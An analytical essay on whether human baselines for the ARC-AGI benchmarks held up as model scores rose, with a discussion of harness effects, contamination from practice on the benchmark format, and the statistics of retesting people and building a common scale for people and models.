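In September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and relies on the model to keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. The choice of harness made a large difference even for a very strong model, GPT-6 Astra, whose best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

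ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI. The Standard harness comes closer to this ideal for comparisons between two models. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, and a model that takes good notes can make up for much of what it forgets. But human testers could remember their thoughts without writing them down after every move. For comparisons with people, the Provider Adapter is fairer because it restores a kind of memory that people had, without adding the code interpreter that they lacked.

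## Did the human calibration hold once models improved?

While every model scores near zero, only human results can show whether a benchmark works. Once models improve, their results provide a second test. If the answer keys are right, strong models should eventually solve nearly every task. As scores rise, it should be clear which groups of people models have outscored, and when. A model that outscores people on the benchmark should also do well on other tasks that need the same ability.

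Rising model scores test some parts of a human calibration better than others. When a model solves a task, it confirms that a solver can find the official answer, but only new tests of people could confirm that the average person solves 60% of such tasks.

### ARC-AGI-1: from 0% to 98.5%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models became far larger over the same period. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this slow progress as a strength of the benchmark, because scores rose only when models began to reason at length before answering. Models that don't reason this way still performed poorly in March 2026.

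The 5% underestimated what language models could contribute at the time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a June 2024 score of 43.0% for Ryan Greenblatt's system, in which a language model wrote and refined thousands of candidate programs per task.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The crowd workers in LeGris and colleagues' study had averaged 60% after two attempts, on public tasks that are probably easier than o3's. So o3 clearly beat the average worker. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set, while most of the workers saw only five puzzles.

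The next human scores for models to pass were the 97% and 98% of the two strong testers. Claude Fable 5 had passed both by June 2026 with 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Nine later entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also scored 98.5%, and none scored higher.

On a set of 100 tasks, a score of 98.5% would mean losing credit for 1.5 tasks. If ten models each missed an average of 1.5 tasks at random, they would all get the same score less than once in 10,000 tries, so they probably all fail the same one or two tasks. Either those tasks are hard for every current model or their official answers are wrong or ambiguous, and a few careful people could find out which. In either case, the highest achievable score must be close to 98.5% or above it, because a model is very unlikely to produce an entire wrong grid that matches a wrong answer key.

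### When models passed people on ARC-AGI-2

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, language models without a reasoning phase scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize reported that by December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. According to Chollet and colleagues, a harness from the company Poetiq, which has a model repeatedly check and revise its solutions, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

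The date when models passed people depends on which human score is used for comparison. In the next table, the March 2026 score comes from IntuitionLabs. The 95% is an expectation from before the launch, when Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that a smart person should score above 95% without training.

| Human figure | A model score above it | Date |
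|---|---|---|
| 53%, the lowest estimate of the average | 54%, Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | December 2025 |
| 60%, the average announced at launch | 72.9%, Johan Land's system | February 2026 |
| 66%, the average on public evaluation tasks | 72.9%, Johan Land's system | February 2026 |
| 75%, the average on all final tasks | 83.3%, GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 |
| 95%, expected of a smart person | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 | November 2026 |
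| 100%, the panel | None | |

The four averages span 22 points, but models passed all of them within about four months, so the choice of average hardly affects the date when models passed the average person. The choice between an average person and the panel matters much more, because models passed the average long ago and still have not reached the panel's 100%. Nobody knows whether a smart person would score 95%, because each tester attempted only about 33 test pairs and none took the whole test.

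### A predicted limit of 95%

After a Google system scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, one critic of the human figures predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. On many tasks, more than half of the testers had failed. The critic suspected that some of these tasks had several equally good answers, or required an idea that even a capable solver would find only by luck.

GPT-6 scored exactly 95.0% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on 17 November. On a set of 120 tasks, these scores mean 114 and 115 correct, so the prediction failed by one task. IntuitionLabs mentions earlier claims of 97.9% for a system by Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one by Imbue, but ARC Prize lists neither on its community leaderboard.

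The result also helps to explain why people scored so low. If a model can score 95.8%, flawed tasks lower a perfect solver's score by at most about four points. They can't lower the average tester's score by much more, so they explain only a small part of the 40 points that tester lost. The rest must come from difficulty, low effort or lack of time. However, a model trained on many ARC tasks may have learned which of several reasonable answers the designers tend to prefer, which human testers had no chance to learn.

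### Practice on the format

ARC Prize believes that such training has happened, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes without being given them. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model, but they can't tell whether this happened "accidentally or intentionally", or how much it raised the scores.

The private test sets were meant to prevent memorisation, and nobody claims that models memorised the private answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a less direct way to prepare a model for the test, in which a developer has the model invent and solve tasks like the public ones, keeps the solutions that a program can verify, and trains the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks. Most private tasks would then resemble ones the model had practised, leaving it little to work out during the test.

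Good human calibration can make it easier for models to raise their scores by practising on tasks like the public ones. The more closely designers match the public and private sets, as they did for ARC-AGI-2, the more this practice helps on the private set.

Very small specialised networks can solve a sizeable share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and no general training on text. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, about three quarters of the crowd workers' average after two attempts, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random values for each puzzle, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Few people would say that either has a large share of a person's general reasoning ability. A percentage of the human score can therefore mean something different for a specialised program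 than for a person who has never seen the puzzles.

High scores still have some value after practice, because each private task has its own rule, which the solver has to find from a few examples. But the original claim was about solving problems that one couldn't prepare for, and the scores no longer measure that cleanly.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9%

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September.

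Custom harnesses reached that level earlier on the easier public games. ARC Prize lists self-reported scores of 63.1% in May and 100.0% in July. It also lists a score of 50.2% for the Duke team's coding agent, dated 13 March, before the benchmark's launch. If the average tester would score 48% on these games, as OpenAI estimates, that agent roughly matched them when official scores were below 1%. Memory and code were not always enough, though. ARC Prize adapted the general-purpose agent OpenClaw to the games and allowed it both, but it scored only 5.2%.

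ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, using both official harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% score is the best of six results that average 98.3%, so its lead over 98.6% probably means little. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affected scores. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

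Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. It would also be fair to use OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, for both models. Astra would still be far ahead, because GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 30% with that harness, according to an estimate from the scorecard quoted by the forum commenter intenex.

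At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A typical human finisher would beat that baseline on at most half of the levels. Astra would still lead under the stricter baseline from the launch, which was only about a tenth shorter on the replaced public games.

The replays suggest that Astra worked out the rules rather than just trying many moves. In a shorthand it invented for the game, it noted where objects were, what each control did and the order of its next steps. In one note, it planned to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. The benchmark's designers wanted to test this kind of behaviour.

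### The prediction about efficiency

ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but now says this holds only for brute-force methods. It says frontier models show a more "binary-like pattern", playing about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

Other models' scores fit this description. Of the 19 entries with an ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's list for June to November 2026, ten are below 11% and six are above 95%. Only Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fall between. The list doesn't separate scores from the two harnesses, and the switch to the Provider Adapter probably widened the gap. Still, most models are either far below or far above the average person, so we would have learned little about them from a precise human average.

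The human baseline was useful in one respect, because it let ARC Prize discover that its prediction was wrong. Recording only whether a model finished could not have shown that Astra needed fewer moves than people.

### Human parity and general intelligence

ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed people by the benchmark's own measure, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

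ARC Prize is cautious because it defines AGI broadly. A model that fails at simple games doesn't meet that definition, but one that wins them may lack many skills the games don't test. Critics may still think ARC Prize is changing its standard for AGI, because it presents the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. If a gap of unknown size remains at a score of 100%, a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the gap has closed.

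Chollet proposed a different test in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can recursively improve itself and produce open-ended innovation. Neither sounds easy for ordinary people. If the next benchmark no longer requires tasks to be easy for ordinary people because nobody can find any that are still hard for AI, that would be better evidence for AGI by Chollet's test than Astra's score.

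### Did the ability carry over to other tests?

If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to learn, a large gain on it should usually come with gains elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an early check of this with Claude Opus 5, the first model to do fairly well on the official test. Guanghan Ning ran the model on Witness, a private puzzle benchmark, where it only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3.

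Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, although Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though small. Training on the format remains a plausible partial explanation for Opus 5's lead.

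Astra's results on other tests are mixed. The first row below uses the Standard harness for both models, and the other figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
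| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

TNW reports that OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement after publication, so differences of a point or two are unreliable. The large gains in science, professional work and mathematics suggest that the ARC-AGI-3 result reflects more than practice on games. But the broad index stayed flat, and someone who knew only the ARC-AGI-3 result would have expected it to rise.

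GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average person, when its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%. The harness explains part of that gap, but even with OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the estimated human average on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. So a model could beat people at finding rules in static puzzles and still trail them when it had to discover the rules by acting.

### BrowseComp and OSWorld

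OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether models can find obscure facts on the web. GPT-4o scored 0.6%, or 1.9% with browsing, but OpenAI's specialised Deep Research agent already scored 51.5%. People working without AI assistance, with about two hours per question, gave up on 71% of the questions. Their answers matched the official ones on 86% of the rest, or about 25% of all questions.

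OpenAI reports that Astra now scores 91.5%, so most of the questions that people abandoned must have had answers that a persistent searcher could find. The human score measured what people achieve in two hours, not the highest score possible. However, a model searching the open web may come across discussions of the benchmark itself, which could inflate its score.

OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests the use of ordinary computer programs. People completed 72.4% of its 369 tasks, and the best model completed 12.2%. Astra's current score of 72.6% doesn't show that it matches people, because it comes from a later version, OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline and gave partial credit. To compare the two, people would have to do the same tasks and be scored in the same way.

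### Are the same tasks hard for people and models?

Two test takers who both score 60% may have solved different tasks. If their successes were unrelated, only 36% of the tasks would have been solved by both. The human score is easier to interpret when the same tasks are hard for people and models, because an improving model then learns to solve roughly the tasks most people can do before those few people can.

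Sets of tasks that are harder for people are often harder for models too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Every model in ARC Prize's list with a score on both also does worse on ARC-AGI-2, but the size of the drop varies widely. GPT-6.2 loses less than three points, while Inkling 2 Mini falls from 84.5% to 49.3%. People's average success rates on the two barely differed, but those rates came from very different groups of testers.

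Agreement is weaker for individual tasks. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on arithmetic, anagrams, science questions and other tasks. Models generally made more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder, but they also failed some of the easiest ones. Newer models improved mostly on the hard tasks, so no tasks were easy enough that users could trust the models to get them right. Fithian found a similar mismatch in METR's tasks, and Kang and colleagues found one in image questions.

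Human results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show which games will be hard for a model either. Few people won bp35, and Claude Opus 4.6 also failed it, with or without the Duke harness. But that harness turned the variant of tr87 from nearly impossible to easy for the same model, so any ranking of games by how hard they are for a model has to specify the harness.

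## What would a sound human calibration require?

Better planning and some extra testing would have filled most of the gaps in the human data for the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Two standards for human baselines appeared in 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 came out.

### Two standards from 2025

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines for foundation models and published a checklist for baseline studies, based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, list some of the faults the review found: small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores without any measure of uncertainty.

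*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of what it asks about human baselines would suit any benchmark. It sets a minimum for each item and a higher standard for full credit:

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely sampling bias |
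| Their results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources | Pay or other motivation, time actually spent, and any problems during the test |

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why it has none and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor baseline can earn full credit if the developer describes it fully.

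Little evidence exists yet on whether developers follow either standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for six tests, the model outscored the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three.

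Reed and colleagues disclose a mismatch even in that comparison. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. The format affects how models compare. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to select every correct one.

*ARC-AGI-3* meets several of STREAM's reporting criteria by including pay, time limits and the time people actually spent. But it gives no confidence interval for any human result, and its participant count doesn't match ARC Prize's own account of the data.

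Romero and colleagues point out that any such baseline loses much of its value when the benchmark's makers change it or replace it with a harder one. A benchmark whose tasks keep changing therefore needs a budget for repeated human testing.

### Decisions to make before testing

The makers of a new benchmark should first write down the claim they want to make, because it determines how strict the rule for accepting tasks must be. Two successes among ten testers are enough to claim that a task is possible. To claim that tasks are easy for people, the makers could require five. A task that one person in five can solve passes the two-person rule 62% of the time, but the five-person rule only 3% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more good tasks. A task that half of people can solve passes it 62% of the time, compared with 99% under the two-person rule.

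The claim also determines the reference group. For abstract puzzles, the exact mix of occupations may not matter much. Chollet and colleagues asked the ARC-AGI-2 testers about their work, technical experience and skill at puzzles, among other things, and found no clear, statistically significant relationship between any of these and performance. But all the testers had volunteered for a paid session, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't cover.

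Benchmark makers should publish their exclusion rules before anyone takes the test. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on people working with AI, researchers removed 16 of 502 participants under simple rules they had registered in advance: ten failed an attention check, two admitted using AI without permission, two gave nonsense answers, one took part twice and one didn't finish. A game benchmark could exclude any session in which the player fails a question about the controls or leaves the keyboard for five minutes. Makers can also publish the results with and without the exclusions to show how much they matter.

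A pilot can expose problems with pay and instructions before the main study. *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, which presents a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, paid its first batch of online workers $5 each, and some didn't follow the instructions. With data collection already under way, the study raised the pay to $10, admitted only workers with a better record, gave each person more puzzles and later moved to another recruitment site. These changes were sensible, but the human results combine people tested under different conditions. If a benchmark's makers treat the first batch as a pilot and leave it out of the results, they can change the procedure freely before the main study.

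A small pilot will reveal confusing instructions, but it can't precisely measure the effect of pay on scores. Benchmark makers would need about 390 plays under each pay scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 42% to 52%. They would need more if each person plays several games.

People and models should then get the same tasks, answer options and scoring. Kang and colleagues found that the number of options alone can change the result. They had cut 192 image questions to two options each, and when they restored the original two to five, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. They recommend letting people zoom in when small details matter, or labelling the human score as limited by the display. If identical conditions would disadvantage one side, as when a model loses its memory between moves, benchmark makers can test that side under both identical and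 adjusted conditions and publish both scores.

### Testing the chosen tasks on new people

The people whose results were used to select a benchmark's tasks can't also provide an unbiased human score for those tasks. Statisticians call this error circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to select what to study and then to draw conclusions about it.

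The bias arises because a task's result depends on both its true difficulty and which people tried it. A rule that keeps tasks with many solvers also favours tasks that happened to get stronger testers. Testing the kept tasks on new people removes this bias because their results played no part in the selection. If 10% of people can solve a task, 10% of a new random group will solve it on average, however many succeeded in the first group.

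The earlier example of 400 candidate tasks, half solvable by 50% of people and half by 10%, shows the size of the effect under the two-solver rule:

| | Ten testers per task | Five testers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the kept tasks, first group | 45% | 56% |
| Average on the same tasks, new people | 42% | 46% |

With ten testers, selection adds only three points to the overall average. With five testers, it adds ten points.

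*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found the same mechanism in a real dataset. Other researchers had built a replica of the test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose photographs partly by how many people agreed that each one showed the object named in its label. Using these ratings for selection made them biased estimates, so the study collected new ratings from 40 people per photograph. When it matched the datasets using five raters instead of ten, the gap in model accuracy between the original and the replica grew from 12 to 14 points.

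Benchmark makers have to report the retest results for every task they selected. If they drop the tasks that do badly in the retest, the retest becomes another round of selection, and they need a third group of people. A retest also doesn't correct for low effort or an unrepresentative sample, because the second group may have the same problems as the first.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) came close to being such a retest for ARC-AGI-3. The researchers recruited people online, asked each to complete three of the 25 public games while thinking aloud, and published 144 plays by 64 people. But they wanted to study how people learn the rules, and the dataset contains only successful plays, so it can't provide a new completion rate. If they had also published the number of failed plays, readers could have checked the 42% completion rate from ARC Prize's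 own testers.

### How many people does it take?

If a share p of people can complete a task and n randomly chosen people try it, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a completion rate near 50%, a sample of ten people gives a margin of error of 31 percentage points, and 25 people give 20 points. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 100 people, and halving it again to five takes about 400.

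The average over many tasks is much more precise. If ten people try each of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, there are 1,350 plays, and treating them as independent gives a margin of under three points. In practice, they aren't independent, because a strong player tends to win several games. If each person plays m games and any two of that person's results have a correlation of r, the margin grows by a factor of

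√(1 + (m − 1)r).

With nine games per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, which raises the margin to about four points.

You can't tell much about any one game from a precise average completion rate. An average of 50% could come from 125 games that 54% of people can win and ten that nobody can. Luck can also make equally hard games look different. If half of people could win each of the 135 games and ten people tried each one, about seven games would have two or fewer winners and another seven would have eight or more. The makers shouldn't call the first seven hard and the second seven easy on this evidence.

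The number of games also limits how far the results generalise. If the true completion rates of games of this kind have a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 135 games leaves a margin of error of more than three points on their average, no matter how many people play each game.

### What would it cost?

At the rates ARC Prize paid, a play costs about $17 if people play nine games per session and win half of them. The next table shows the cost of retesting all 135 games at that price. The margin for the average accounts for the correlation of 0.2.

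| New people per game | Plays | Margin for one game | Margin for the average | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,350 | 31 points | 4 points | $23,000 |
| 25 | 3,375 | 20 points | 3 points | $57,000 |
| 100 | 13,500 | 10 points | 1 point | $230,000 |

Rooms, staff and recruitment would cost extra, and the payments would be about 40% higher if each person produced only six usable plays, as in the original study. Even so, the smallest retest would cost about as much as ARC Prize's $26,098 run of GPT-6 Astra on 55 games.

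Testing 100 people on every game would also expose some of the private games to about 1,500 people. A two-stage design would reduce the cost and the risk of leaks. The makers could test every game on ten new people, then test the ten games with the fewest winners on 100 more people each. The second stage would cost about $17,000, bringing the total to about $40,000. The completion rates for those ten games should come only from the second stage, because bad luck in the first stage would have helped select them.

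Static puzzles are cheaper to test, especially online. For ARC-AGI-1, LeGris and colleagues paid the equivalent of $2 per attempt before bonuses. The supervised sessions for ARC-AGI-2 cost up to about $8 per attempted test pair. At those rates, having 100 people try each of 120 puzzles would cost about $24,000 online and nearly $100,000 under supervision. Supervision protects better against inattention and against testers who get their answers from AI.

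### Including tasks that models can solve

To fix the floor effect, a benchmark needs some tasks that current models can solve. More human testing can't fix it. Burnell and colleagues recommend tasks ranging from those people find easy to those at the limits of human ability, and suggest item response theory as one way to combine the results.

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model, which assumes that every task separates strong and weak test takers equally sharply (a = 1 in the formula given earlier). Because people and models have attempted the same tasks, a single analysis can estimate the ability of both and the difficulty of every task. Suppose a typical person has an ability of 5, one model has an ability of 0, and a weaker model has an ability of −2. Their chances of success would be:

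| Task difficulty | Typical person | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 73% | 2% | 0.2% |

Both models score near zero on the hardest tasks. The easiest tasks separate the models clearly, but nearly all people solve them. The middle tasks put people and models on the same scale, because both sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on them. A model that fails every task can't be placed on that scale, since any sufficiently low ability would fit its results.

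ARC-AGI-2 was designed partly to widen the useful range of scores, but it didn't do so for the models of the time. Chollet and colleagues list seven leading systems that scored between 0.9% and 3.0% in May 2025, all below the 5% at which they consider scores meaningful. The same systems scored between 17% and 56% on ARC-AGI-1. If half the tasks had been as hard as those in ARC-AGI-1, the seven would have scored between about 9% and 29%, and ARC Prize could still have reported the harder half separately.

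Brute-force search had solved many of the easier tasks in ARC-AGI-1, so Chollet and colleagues had a reason to leave such tasks out. An easy task helps only if models need the tested ability to solve it. The first levels in ARC-AGI-3 are easy tasks, but they carry too little weight to affect the total much. Publishing a separate score for each level number would make better use of them.

The scale also depends on good human data. For a task that half of people can solve, testing ten people gives an estimate of difficulty that is only accurate to within about 1.2 units either way, which is more than half the distance between rows in the table. Testing a hundred people reduces this margin to 0.4. Romero and colleagues warn that item response theory needs dense and representative data, which researchers often don't have.

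### When different tasks are hard for people and models

Putting people and models on a single scale assumes that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of solving any given task. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between two populations aren't valid without it.

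The assumption can fail even between groups of people. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test for native English speakers and people still learning English. A wordy problem may be harder for the learners than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. The usual remedy is to find and remove such questions.

To find tasks whose relative difficulty differs between humans and models, researchers can estimate each task's difficulty separately from human and model results. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) did this with Rasch models and calculated the correlation between the two sets of estimates. But a high overall correlation can hide large shifts in a few tasks. To detect those shifts, researchers need anchor tasks whose relative difficulty is stable. Otherwise, they can't tell whether models are weaker in general or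 a particular task is unusually hard for them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addressed this problem in translated benchmarks. For each language, it used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, then looked for shifts in individual questions.

Romero and colleagues believe there is enough evidence of correlated errors in people and AI to make a common scale possible, given a good measure of difficulty. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) partly supports this. Object classes that people recognise easily were generally easier for models too, but some classes clearly did not follow this trend.

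If the order of difficulty differs, the human lead depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose people solve 90% of spatial puzzles and 30% of search puzzles, while a model solves 10% and 90%:

| Share of spatial puzzles | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 25% | 45% | 70% |

Human testing cannot show how many puzzles should favour people and how many should favour models. Removing every puzzle that favours one side would make the scale more consistent, but it would also remove the best evidence of how people and models differ. Reporting the two kinds of puzzle separately is more informative. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a statistical alternative that places every model and every question on a map. For a given overall ability and difficulty, a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly.

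*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares model answers with a Rasch scale built from human data and states that it hasn't established invariance between the two. Makers of a benchmark on which models score near zero should also state that they haven't established invariance, since they can't estimate which tasks are hard for models until models solve some of them. They can still report raw success rates for people and models, which don't depend on a common scale.

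A sound calibration would also require repeating the check for each new model, because models differ. Of the 518 image questions that people in Kang and colleagues' study got right with the question in advance and unlimited time, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models.
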